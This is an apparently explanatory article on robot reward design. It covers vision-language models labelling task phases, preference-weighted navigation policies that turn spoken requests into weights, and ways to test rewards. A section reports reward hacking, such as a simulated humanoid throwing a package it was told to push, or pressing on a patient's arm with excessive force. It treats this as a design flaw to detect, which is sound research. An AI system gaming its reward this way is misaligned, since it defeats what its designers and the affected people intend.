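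Another risk of setting the progress weight to zero in one phase is that the robot could in principle earn progress rewards by going back and forth, like the robot that shuttled between A and B. With a constant weight, the reward for moving forward and the penalty for moving back the same distance cancel out, apart from discounting. In the worked example, however, advancing 2 units in the cruise phase earns 1 point from the progress term, while pulling back 2 units in the retraction phase loses none.

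In the example, the robot would lose reward by doing this, because the other penalties bring the combined reward for the two steps to −3. There is no sign that the trained robot behaved this way, but a designer who reduced the penalties would need to check for this behavior.

The formula for training the vision-language model also contradicts its stated purpose. Tian and colleagues add the entropy of the model's answer to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to prevent overconfidence in ambiguous places. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

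H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

It is 0 when one phase has all the probability and about 1.39 when the four phases are equally likely. Minimising it therefore encourages confident answers. To discourage them, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract the entropy:

loss = −log p(correct label) − β × H

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the effect. The sign in the guidewire paper may be a misprint, or the code may use a negative coefficient. If the code follows the printed formula, the model will tend to give nearly all the probability to one phase, and the reward will jump between phases instead of blending them.

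### Crediting partial progress in recorded attempts

A large model can also identify phases after an attempt ends. *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these phases to reward partial progress instead of changing the weights on reward terms.

Their robots earn a reward only for completing a task, so an attempt that lifts a needle and then drops it earns nothing for the lift. The system finds such useful parts in four steps:

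1. Before the new policy starts training, other policies record a fixed collection of attempts.
2. GPT-5.4 looks at each attempt once. It returns the furthest phase that the robot reached, the interval in which it first got there, and a confidence score.
3. A program discards the answer if the confidence is below 0.70, the robot made no progress or the timing is unclear.
4. The program adds a reward to the recorded steps around the first arrival.

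GPT-5.4 receives six composite images in time order, each with a full view and close-ups, and a seventh image showing what changed between the start and the end. People supply the ordered list of phases and describe what each one looks like. For picking up a needle, the phases are clear failure, approach, contact or grasp, lift, and stable success. If two neighbouring phases both seem possible, GPT-5.4 is instructed to choose the earlier one.

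The new reward at step t is

r̃(t) = r(t) + g(k) / |W| if t is in W, and r(t) otherwise

Here r(t) is the original reward, k is the furthest phase reached, and g(k) is the total credit for reaching it. W is the set of steps within 10 steps of the middle of the arrival interval, and |W| is the number of steps in W. The value of g(k) is 0 for approaching, 0.20 for grasping, 0.55 for lifting or bringing the object to its goal, and 0.90 for success.

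Suppose GPT-5.4 judges that the robot first lifted the needle between steps 36 and 44. The middle is step 40, so W contains the 21 steps from 30 to 50, and each receives 0.55 / 21 ≈ 0.026. If the needle later falls and the robot lifts it again, the attempt earns no further credit.

SAC then trains on batches of 60% recorded and 40% new experience. It samples steps near the first arrival more often, and the policy also learns to imitate the actions in those steps. During SAC training, the policy imitates a recorded action only if the critic's value estimate for it is at least as high as for the policy's own action.

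New attempts earn only the original success reward, so the robot cannot earn extra credit by finding new behaviour that GPT-5.4 would rate highly but that fails at the task. GPT-5.4's mistakes about the recorded attempts can still mislead the robot, because the added credit is not potential-based.

### SurgPhaseBench

Liuchen and colleagues tested the method on SurgPhaseBench, their set of 12 simulated surgical tasks with ordered phases. They trained policies on five of them: picking up a block, picking up a needle, transferring a peg, inserting a shunt (a small tube) and pulling gauze. The other seven show that the benchmark can represent a wider range of tasks, such as threading and stacking, but the results do not include them.

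The table shows average success on the five tasks after 120,000 updates, with eight seeds per method.

| Feedback | Average success |
|---|---|
| Success reward only | 12.3% |
| One rating per attempt | 27.9% |
| Comparisons between pairs | 35.0% |
| CLIP with one view | 44.0% |
| CLIP with the same images as GPT-5.4 | 52.1% |
| Phase and first arrival from GPT-5.4 | 75.2% |
| True phases from the simulator | 88.6% |

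CLIP is an older model that scores how well an image matches a text. Given the same images, the phase method did better than CLIP on every task except picking up a needle, where it reached 72.5% and CLIP 75.6%. The result with true phases shows that more accurate labels could add about 13 percentage points.

The 23-point lead over CLIP comes partly from differences in how the two methods used the recordings. In a separate experiment with a longer training budget, Liuchen and colleagues gave CLIP the same imitation, timing window and training method as the phase method. CLIP then reached 76.0% and the phase method 84.8%, a difference of 8.8 points.

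Another experiment kept GPT-5.4, the images and the learning method the same and changed only the form of the model's answer. Success was 84.2% when the model gave the phase and arrival time, compared with 76.8% when it gave a single score. Much of the difference came from inserting the shunt, where success rose from 58% to 78%. The average gain on the other four tasks was about 4 percentage points.

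The reward formula also needs imitation to work well. In another test on the needle task, the full method reached 86.8% success. A version with the phase rewards but without initial imitation of the recordings reached only 12.6%. A version that gave credit for the phase, but did not place that credit at the first arrival, reached 56.2%.

The timing matters partly because training used a low discount factor, γ = 0.80, on four of the five tasks. At that setting, a reward ten steps away counts for 11% of its value, and one 40 steps away for about a ten-thousandth. The low discount factor may also partly explain why training with the success reward alone performed poorly, since attempts on those tasks can last 75 or 90 steps.

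### Where the recordings come from

The method can only reuse behaviour that appears in the recordings. In the main experiments, the recordings came from policies trained with detailed rewards that used private information from the simulator. Someone had to design those rewards, which weakens the claim that the method avoids this work.

Liuchen and colleagues also tested recordings from other sources. Average success was 84.8% with the original recordings, 73.3% with recordings from policies trained only on the success reward, and 33.7% with recordings of random movements. Policies trained only on the success reward are the most useful source for a new task because they need no detailed reward, but they still had to practise for about 500,000 steps per task before the new policy began training.

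Most of the recorded attempts can be failures. In the peg task, only 21.7% of them completed the task, but 71.7% grasped the peg and 41.7% lifted it. The new policy completed the task 73.4% of the time.

### GPT-5.4's accuracy as an observer

GPT-5.4 often chose the wrong phase. Across the five simulated tasks, it identified the exact phase in 33% to 58% of attempts and came within one phase in 73% to 91%. Its arrival time estimates were off by 8 to 25 steps on average, depending on the task. Since the program gives credit only within 10 steps of the estimate, some of the credit must have gone to the wrong part of the recording.

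Exact agreement was lowest for inserting the shunt, because the final position is hard to see, yet the phase labels helped most on this task. A rough estimate of how far an attempt got can therefore be useful, especially when the alternative is a single score. All 960 queries cost about $7.20 and used 6,720 images, instead of the 88,800 needed to score every step.

In 45 videos of a physical robot under human control, GPT-5.4 identified the exact phase in 71% and came within one phase in 91%. Liuchen and colleagues then used 97 recorded attempts to train a policy for a physical robot arm to pick up a block with a surgical instrument. After 100 more steps of practice, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. It succeeded in 11 of 20 when the program instead used a score for each frame, and in 6 of 20 when it spread the credit evenly over each attempt. The policy probably learned mostly from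 the recordings, because the practice was so short.

### What the two systems ask of the large model

| | Guidewire system | Phase and first arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the model | Which phase is the robot in now? | How far did this attempt get, and when? |
| Time of the query | During policy training | Before policy training, once per recording |
| Model | Qwen2.5-VL-3B with fine-tuning | GPT-5.4 without fine-tuning |
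| What people provide | Labelled examples, phase formulas and base weights | Ordered phases, visual descriptions and credit for each phase |
| Effect on the reward | Changes the balance between terms | Adds credit to selected recorded steps |

The guidewire model has to recognise the phase before the outcome of the attempt is known, while GPT-5.4 has the easier task of reviewing a finished attempt. GPT-5.4's answers are also easier to check, because they form a fixed list that a person can inspect and correct before training begins. Neither model has to run when the trained robot is in use.

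Choosing weights by the furthest phase reached so far suits tasks with a clear order, such as grasp, lift and place. It is less suitable for guiding a wire, where the robot may cruise, retract and cruise again. These phases have no fixed order, so the furthest one reached would not indicate what the robot should do next.

The credit for first arrival also does not set priorities within a phase, so a rough lift and a gentle lift earn the same credit. A designer who wants the robot to be faster in one phase and gentler in another still needs reward terms for speed and force, with weights that change between phases. In the guidewire system, people had to choose those weights.

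Neither system has yet worked on living tissue. The guidewire moved through an artificial vessel model under an overhead camera, and the physical robot trained with GPT-5.4's feedback picked up a block. Karstensen, Ritter and colleagues (2022) came closer without a large model. In *Learning-based autonomous vascular guidewire navigation without human demonstration in the venous system*, they used reinforcement learning to steer a guidewire through the veins of a pig's liver outside the body. Chen and colleagues say animal trials are a necessary next step for their robot, while Tian and colleagues plan to start with vessels that change shape and with anatomy from individual patients.

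## Setting the weights at run time in robot navigation

The guidewire robot's weights had an effect only during training. A robot in a home or a shop gets requests after training, such as to hurry or to stay away from a sleeping child. To follow these requests without retraining, the robot needs a policy that takes the weights as an input and a way to turn words into weights while it is in use.

### Training one policy for many weightings

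De Heuvel and colleagues trained their navigation policy with an algorithm from *PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022). It works in five steps:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random preference vector λ, such as 0.7 for distance and 0.3 for efficiency.
2. The policy π(a|s, λ) receives λ along with the state and acts on it for the whole episode.
3. The program stores every step, with the value of each reward term kept separate.
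4. It stores the same step several more times, each time with a different random vector.
5. The critic learns from all these copies, and the policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly under the given vector.

The critic has one output for each objective:

Q(s, a, λ) = (Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ)

The policy is then trained to maximise λ₁Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + … + λₙQₙ. The critic also needs λ as an input, because the expected return on each objective depends on the robot's future behaviour, which λ affects.

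Step 4 is possible because the program can recompute a stored step's reward for any weight vector, just as it can when a designer changes the weights during SAC training. Without these copies, some preferences would have too little data. Basaklar and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that falls sooner when it favours speed, so its fast episodes are short and contribute few steps.

Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) tested this reuse of experience on six simulated robots, with five seeds each, in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. On the humanoid, the average return over a range of preference vectors rose from 323 to 1,613. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the average hardly changed, but the policy covered a narrower range of trade-offs. The method therefore usually helps, but a designer should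 check how the policy behaves at extreme preferences.

Basaklar and colleagues also address objectives with different scales. Suppose one objective ranges from 0 to 1, another ranges from 1 to 10, and the user weights them 0.9 and 0.1. An action that scores (0.9, 1) has a weighted sum of 0.91, while one that scores (0.1, 10) has a weighted sum of 1.09. Maximising the weighted sum would select the second action, although the user cares mostly about the first objective. PD-MORL therefore also favours actions whose scores point in a similar direction to the preference vector. This helps in the example, but the policy no longer maximises the weighted sum. Putting the terms on a common scale, as de Heuvel and colleagues did, is a simpler way to reduce the problem.

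### How well the policy followed its weights

In de Heuvel and colleagues' system, the three adjustable weights add up to 1. Collisions and progress towards the goal have a separate, fixed weight of 1, so no preference vector can remove them from the reward.

With PD-MORL, the robot reached its goal without a collision in all 100 simulated episodes for each of the 33 weight vectors tested. SAC trained with the weights as an input, but without PD-MORL's additions, succeeded in 45% of episodes, or 55% with a lower discount factor. Giving an ordinary algorithm the weights was therefore not enough for this task, though the comparison does not show which addition mattered most.

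With all the adjustable weight on distance, the robot's closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres. A policy trained only on progress and collisions came within 0.64 metres. The robot kept the larger distance by driving closer to obstacles, a trade-off the user did not explicitly request. Every test vector set at least one of the three weights to zero, so the tests did not cover mixtures of all three.

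The person stood still throughout training. When a simulated person walked towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the robot still avoided collisions but swerved more sharply. The policy also avoided collisions on two physical robots, a Turtlebot and a Toyota Human Support Robot, where a tracking system supplied the moving person's position. A version trained without that position came within 0.52 metres of the person, even with all the adjustable weight on keeping its distance.

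Researchers have since applied preference vectors to other kinds of robot. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) uses them for humanoids. In *MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026), a language model splits "Open the drawer carefully" into the task of opening the drawer and a vector of 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety.

### Inferring weights from people

Few people could say whether they want a distance weight of 0.6 or 0.8, so in *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to infer the weights. They trained a simulated robot to search houses for objects, with adjustable weights for saving time, taking short paths, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. They used a version of PPO and drew a new set of weights for each episode.

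After training, the researchers kept the policy fixed and looked for the reward weights that best matched a person's wishes. They used demonstrations to find the weights under which the policy was most likely to take the same actions. They used comparisons to find the weights that best explained which runs the person preferred. Some comparisons were between groups of runs, which made differences in style easier to see. They also gave ChatGPT a written instruction and asked it for the weights directly.

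The table shows how similar the inferred weights were to weights chosen by experts, where 1 means the same proportions. The last column shows how often people preferred a run made with the weights for the situation described over a run made with the weights for another situation. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Source of the weights | Similarity to experts' weights | Preferred run |
|---|---|---|
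| One demonstration | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.36 | 55% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two runs | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five runs | 0.86 | 59% |
| ChatGPT with step-by-step reasoning | 0.61 | 60% |

These similarity scores look better than they are. In the examples that Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT, a typical vector has 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the other four. Equal weights on all five would score 0.71 against such a vector. If the experts' weights followed this pattern, ChatGPT's weights were less accurate than equal weights, which ignore the instruction. People still judged the runs that used its weights second best, so similarity between vectors may be a poor guide to similarity in behaviour.

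Hwang and colleagues left success out of the adjustable objectives because users always want it, but the weights still affected how often the robot completed its task. It found the object in 60% of episodes with equal weights, 50% when safety had priority and 68% when exploring the house had priority.

### From a spoken request to four weights

Sethuraman and colleagues connected large models to a policy based on de Heuvel and colleagues' work. They dropped the weight for imitating a demonstration and used four weights:

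λ = (efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people, speed)

Each weight is between 0 and 1. Three modules produce the weight vector, and the policy keeps driving the robot with the latest vector until a new one arrives.

The table shows how the system handles a shopper's request, "Please keep clear of my path around me!" The wording and most of the numbers are illustrative, but in the robot tests, similar requests produced a weight of at least 0.8 on distance from people.

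| Module | Output | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Context predictor | Supermarket, bright light, one person about 2 metres away, shelves on both sides | 9.6 seconds |
| Rule updater | "In a supermarket, when people are present, keep as far from them as possible" | 5.9 seconds |
| Preference translator | (0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5) | 3.3 seconds |

The context predictor is a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It receives a camera image and fills in a fixed form with the room type, the lighting, whether people are present, the objects in view and their rough distances. It also writes a short summary of the scene.

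The rule updater is a language model that compares the request with the rules in memory. It can add a rule, change one, or delete one that the new request contradicts. If the request leaves out the circumstances, the model takes them from the scene description. It must not add a rule that conflicts with reaching the goal or avoiding collisions. It also writes an explanation for each rule, so a user can find and correct a misunderstanding before it affects the robot again.

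The preference translator, another language model, selects the rules that fit the current scene and turns them into the four weights. If the shopper leaves, the rule no longer applies and the weight on distance from people can fall. If the robot meets another shopper the next day, the rule applies again without a new request.

The name of a weight can mislead a language model. In the office test, giving priority to the speed weight made the robot slower, so the weight apparently controls how strongly the robot limits its speed. A model given only the name "speed" might raise this weight when someone asks the robot to hurry. The prompt therefore has to describe what a high value does.

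### Errors in the weights

Sethuraman and colleagues tested the context predictor on 70 photographs of indoor scenes. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the room correctly in 98.6% of them but recognised only 53.6% of the objects. Rules that depend on the room are therefore more reliable than rules that depend on particular objects, such as glass bottles.

They then tested four language models as preference translators on 27 scenes, using the full system to supply descriptions and rules. People had set each correct weight to 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the average error for each weight.

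| Model | Efficiency | Obstacles | People | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

Mistral Large 2.1 was accurate enough to tell low, medium and high priorities apart in most cases. Gemini's error on distance from people was 0.81, whereas always answering 0.5 would have given an error of at most 0.5. Gemini may have reversed the scale. When GPT-4o mini had to answer in steps of 0.1, its error on the same weight rose from 0.15 to 0.61. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better, but these errors show why each model and prompt needs its own test.

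In a separate study, 24 people looked at pictures of rooms and described how a robot should move there. They then rated the rules and explanations that GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2.1 produced, on a scale from 1 to 7. Mistral's rules scored 6.35 for being easy to interpret, and GPT-4o's scored 6.08. Mistral's explanations of the rules scored 5.88, and GPT-4o's scored 5.29. When the two models were used to translate preferences, their outputs did not differ significantly.

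These ratings are evidence that people thought the rules matched their wishes. No robot used the vectors during the study, so participants could not judge whether a weight of 0.8 would produce the distance they had in mind.

### What the robot did

Sethuraman and colleagues then ran the system on a Toyota Human Support Robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket. The robot drove between a fixed start and goal five times under each condition. The table gives the averages. The times are estimated by dividing path length by speed.

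| Place and request | Speed (m/s) | Distance from person (m) | Path (m) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, no request | 0.23 | 1.01 | 2.82 | 12 |
| Office, keep away from people | 0.17 | 1.25 | 2.66 | 16 |
| Office, slow down near people | 0.09 | 1.07 | 2.83 | 31 |
| Kitchen, no request | 0.24 | 1.42 | 3.26 | 14 |
| Kitchen, keep away from people | 0.09 | 2.01 | 3.88 | 43 |
| Kitchen, take the shortest path | 0.09 | 1.94 | 2.96 | 33 |
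| Supermarket, no request | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.31 | 12 |
| Supermarket, keep away from people | 0.12 | 1.23 | 3.28 | 27 |
| Supermarket, keep away from bottles | 0.19 | no person present | 2.59 | 14 |

Every request changed the measure it targeted in the intended direction. The robot stayed 24% to 42% farther from people when asked to. Its distance from the bottles rose less, from 0.94 to 1.06 metres, because the aisle left little room.

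The requests also had side effects. When asked only to keep its distance, the robot slowed down in all three places, and in the kitchen it took about three times as long to arrive. When asked for the shortest path in the kitchen, it followed a path that was 9% shorter but drove so slowly that the trip took more than twice as long. A user who asks for efficiency probably wants to save time, and de Heuvel and colleagues' original efficiency term penalized time.

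One possible explanation is that the preference translator changed the speed weight as well as the one requested. Another is that the policy learned to drive slowly under these vectors. An earlier rule may also have remained in memory, since the robot's speed and distance from the person were almost the same under both kitchen requests. The full vectors for each run would help to distinguish these causes, but the published results do not include them. Such a system should record the vector along with the robot's behaviour.

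### How far the robot drives before the weights change

When the scene changes, the system has to describe it and translate the rules again:

9.59 + 3.34 = 12.93 seconds

At 0.23 metres per second, the robot covers about 2.97 metres in that time, more than the whole 2.82-metre path in the office. A new request adds 5.94 seconds for updating the rules, bringing the total to 18.87 seconds, or about 4.3 metres of travel. These are averages, and a change just after the camera takes a picture may have to wait for the next one.

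The delay does not slow the policy, which keeps steering around obstacles. Without a request, however, the robot finished each path in about 12 to 14 seconds, so a vector based on an image from the start would have arrived near the end of such a run. The differences in the table must therefore come largely from vectors that were in place before the robot had gone far. They are good evidence that the vectors change behaviour, but only weak evidence that the system can adapt partway through a short trip.

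In the 12.93 seconds before new weights arrive, a person walking towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second covers about 6.5 metres and may already have passed it. The system can adjust the weights for changes that last for minutes, such as entering another room, dimmer lighting, a busy period in a shop or a standing request from a user, but the policy has to handle sudden events, such as someone stepping out of a doorway, a child changing direction or a trolley blocking the aisle.

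De Heuvel and colleagues' policy can respond to a nearby person without new weights because it receives the person's position five times a second. Since the distance penalty applies only near the person, the designer could also keep the distance weight fairly high all the time instead of waiting for a vision-language model to detect someone. A high weight could still make the robot take wider routes in anticipation, so the designer would need to check the effect on travel time.

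Smaller models can shorten the delay. *SocialNav-MoE* (Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao, 2025) trained a model with 5.74 billion parameters to suggest socially acceptable movements. It gave 1.7 answers per second, compared with 0.21 for GPT-4o, but its answers were short instructions, and a full description of a scene takes longer to generate. The system could also skip the description when nothing has changed, or use a fast detector to find people and have the large model identify only the room and the activity.

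### Missed people, conflicting requests and unfamiliar vectors

If the vision-language model misses a person, the rules about people do not apply and the robot may pass too close. If it reports a person who is not there, the robot may slow down or take a detour needlessly. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge both risks and suggest having several models check one another's answers. This could catch some mistakes, but the models might all miss the same half-hidden person. It would also need more computation and could add to the delay. The robot's own person detector is a more direct check. If it finds someone within a few metres, a program can raise the distance weight at once, whatever the vision-language model reports.

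When people make conflicting requests, someone has to decide whose to follow. The rule updater deletes rules that contradict a new request. If one resident asks the robot to hurry in the kitchen and another later asks it to move slowly there, the robot follows the second request, and the first resident may never find out. Sethuraman and colleagues propose asking the user before changing the rules in such cases. Storing who made each request would also help, because the robot could then apply each person's rule when that person is nearby.

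The translator can also produce a vector unlike any used to train the policy. In de Heuvel and colleagues' system, the adjustable weights add up to 1, while in the newer system each of the four weights can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The illustrative vector for the shopper, (0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5), adds up to 2.4, so it would fall outside the training data of a policy trained only on vectors that add up to 1. The paper does not describe the vectors used to train the four-weight policy.

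The sum of the adjustable weights matters because progress and collisions keep a fixed weight of 1. At full speed, de Heuvel and colleagues' robot moves 0.1 metres per step and earns 12.5 for progress. If the adjustable weights add up to 1, their penalties can take away at most 10. If they added up to 2.4, with terms on the same scale, the penalties could take away 24, which would change the balance between the user's wishes and reaching the goal.

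Dividing each weight by the total gives (0.21, 0.21, 0.38, 0.21) after rounding. This keeps the proportions and returns the vector to the range used in training, but a weight that looked close to the maximum is now only 0.38. To make distance dominate, the translator would also have to lower the other three weights. The designer should either train the policy on every vector the translator is allowed to produce, or explain the real scale in the prompt and have a program reject any vector outside it.

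### Alternatives to free choice of weights

Other navigation systems give the large model less freedom. Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2024), in *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, used GPT-4o mini to adjust a classical planner. Because language models are unreliable with numerical weights, they had it rate the importance of each cost from 0 to 10. A program then calculates

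weight = rating / average rating

Each rating is divided by the average rating, so ratings of 9, 3 and 3 become weights of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The model directly sets quantities that have a physical meaning, such as a target speed in metres per second. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tried six requests ten times each. The model adjusted the settings correctly every time for five of them, and eight times out of ten for "Be smoother". Avoiding collisions is a hard limit outside the weighted sum, as in Cai and colleagues' scheme.

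*LISN* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) restricts the choice further by writing the weights for each kind of task into the prompt. To follow a person, for instance, the planner uses a weight of 2.0 for people and 0.5 for the goal. A vision-language model selects the settings about every ten seconds or when a new instruction arrives. The system succeeded in 91.3% of simulated attempts on average, a much higher rate than the methods it was compared with. But the model also marks forbidden areas on the robot's map, which no set of weights could do, so this figure does not isolate the benefit of changing the weights.

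The robot tests by Sethuraman and colleagues leave the same question open, because their baseline had no request at all and they did not test a single, carefully chosen weight vector that stayed the same everywhere. Language models can also help find good fixed priorities before deployment. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards designed by a language model trained better navigation policies than rewards designed by hand.

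*G2-Nav* (2026) keeps its weights fixed while the robot runs. Its developers chose three weights by trying combinations on one recorded drive, then used the same values in all their tests. During a run, a vision-language model scores each person in view. A person the robot should follow gets −1, and everyone else gets 1 to 5, with 3 as the default. The robot can therefore treat two people in the same corridor differently, which a single weight on distance from people cannot do.

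## Testing whether the weights produce the intended behaviour

However the weights were set, someone has to check that the robot behaves as intended. The reward it earns is a poor measure of this, because changing the weights changes how the reward is calculated as well as how the robot behaves.

The passage robot receives a total reward of 88 on the fast route with a contact weight of 1, and 74 on the careful route with a weight of 3. The first total is higher only because each contact subtracts less. Lowering the contact weight to 0 would raise the fast route's total to 100 without changing the robot's behaviour.

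Recomputing every run with one common set of weights makes the totals comparable, but it assumes those weights are right, which is what the test is meant to check. Reporting progress and contacts separately is safer.

### High reward for the wrong behaviour

A robot can also earn a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots trained on rewards written by language models. Of 67 policies for humanoid tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged the behaviour of all nine unnatural.

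The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both received about as much reward as the trained policies on walking and crawling tasks, so the problem was the benchmark's reward, not the training. A designer can write a cheating program like these before training, and if it scores well, the reward needs to be revised.

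In another simulated task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. One policy scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

A designer therefore needs several measures that do not depend on the weights. Each has gaps of its own.

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Success rate | How the robot succeeded, for example by throwing a package that it should have pushed |
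| Number of contacts | How hard each contact was, and whether ten contact steps were ten touches or one long one |
| Force | Short peaks, if the program reports an average, and pressure away from the sensor |
| Closest distance to people | How fast the robot passed, how long it stayed close, and whether it moved nearer to obstacles instead |
| Time to finish | Failed runs, if the average covers only successes, so a robot that fails every hard case can look fast |

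For force and distance, the worst value in each run is usually more informative than the average.

### Policies that succeed but ignore the instructions

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between completing a task and following its instructions. Its Reward Design Agent uses a loop like Eureka's but adds images of the robot. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a term for each one. After a policy has trained on each reward, GPT-5 looks at three attempts, scores every subtask as failed, partly done or done, and describes what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the reward, and the search runs for five rounds.

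The study compared the system with human-written rewards and with Eureka, which used the same language model and the same amount of training. It covered 16 simulated tasks, 12 for a robot arm and four for a humanoid, with three seeds each. The benchmarks' own programs determined whether an attempt succeeded. GPT-4.1 measured alignment with the instructions by rating five videos of each policy, four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives averages, with 1 as the best possible score.

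| Reward | Arm, success | Arm, alignment | Humanoid, success | Humanoid, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka's policies succeeded slightly more often but followed the instructions much less closely. One instruction was to walk behind a package and push it to a target while staying in contact with it, but Eureka's humanoid threw the package to the target.

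The Reward Design Agent's humanoid also took a shortcut at first. It leaned on the box with its torso, which gave full success but an alignment score of only 0.30. GPT-5 noticed the weak hand contact, raised the weight on it and lowered the weight on forward speed. It also changed the form of the reward:

reward for pushing = forward motion × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

Both contact scores range from 0 to 1. In a weighted sum, the robot can make up for missing hand contact with speed, but with multiplication, pushing earns no reward unless both hands are in place. Alignment reached 0.68 by the end of the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

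The images seem to account for most of the improvement. On the package task and a charger-plugging task, adding images to a version of Eureka raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The method still had trouble when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy the current subtask as an input.

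A vision-language model produced all the alignment scores, with no ratings from people. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 so that the judge would be a different model from the designer, but both models come from OpenAI and assessed images against the same instruction, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The scale is also unclear, because the paper describes dividing the ratings by 5, which cannot give less than 0.2, yet reports 0.08 for one policy. Another linear scale would change the reported 49% improvement over Eureka but not the order of the methods.

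*A Bird's-Eye View* retested the Reward Design Agent and found it less consistent on humanoid tasks and on Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks. None of the methods tested there produced policies that were reliably both successful and natural. Video can also be an unreliable way to judge task completion. Human ratings based on video agreed well with the benchmark score on simple arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but poorly on care tasks (0.36) and humanoid tasks (0.26).

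Force is hard to judge from images. In some clips the camera angle hid the outcome, and a vision-language model scored them anyway until people noticed the problem. A model used as a judge should receive measurements such as speed and force along with the images, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

### Rewards that fit only one training setup

Weights can look good because they suit one training setup. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. A reward is overfit if it beats another reward under the algorithm and settings used to choose it, but loses to that reward over a wider range of algorithms and settings.

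Researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards in a food-and-water grid world and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the order had stayed the same. For 107 rewards written by experts, the correlations between the ranking under PPO and the rankings under three other algorithms ranged from −0.04 to 0.25.

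One expert tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with one standard algorithm, then submitted a different reward that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. These scores cover all of training, so both slow learning and bad final behaviour lower them. A grid world is also much simpler than a robot, and the correlations may be higher in other settings. Even so, overfitting can distort comparisons between systems. If a designer tunes the weights for a complete system and then removes one part, performance may fall only because the weights don't suit the reduced system.

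Rewards can also overfit to the test cases. In the same study, 83% of the experts' rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% also worked when they were in opposite corners. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a reward is only evidence of what the designer wants and should be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The method infers which goals could explain the reward and makes the robot act cautiously in new situations.

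Automated searches may have the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View* measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. It tested four methods on ten arm tasks. Between the first and last rounds, the distance clearly fell in one of the 40 combinations and clearly rose in ten. This does not prove overfitting, because different rewards can produce the same good behaviour. But a better score is not evidence that the reward has moved closer to the intended goal.

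The most direct check is to retrain with new seeds, a different discount factor and, if there is enough computing power, a second algorithm. The test cases should be ones nobody used while choosing the weights.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with people's

Retraining is expensive, so it helps to find bad weights before any training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check based on recorded attempts, or trajectories. A person ranks the trajectories from best to worst, and a program ranks them by return. If there are no ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

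(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The full formula also adjusts for ties.

In the passage example, suppose a person prefers the careful route to the middle one and the middle route to the fast one.

| Contact weight | Order by return | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast, middle, careful | −1 |
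| 2.2 | Careful, fast, middle | 0.33 |
| 3 | Careful, middle, fast | 1 |

At a weight of 2.2, the careful route ranks highest, as intended, but the fast route still ranks above the middle one. If the careful route is hard to learn, the robot may learn the fast route instead. The coefficient can reveal this problem, while a test of the best policy alone would not.

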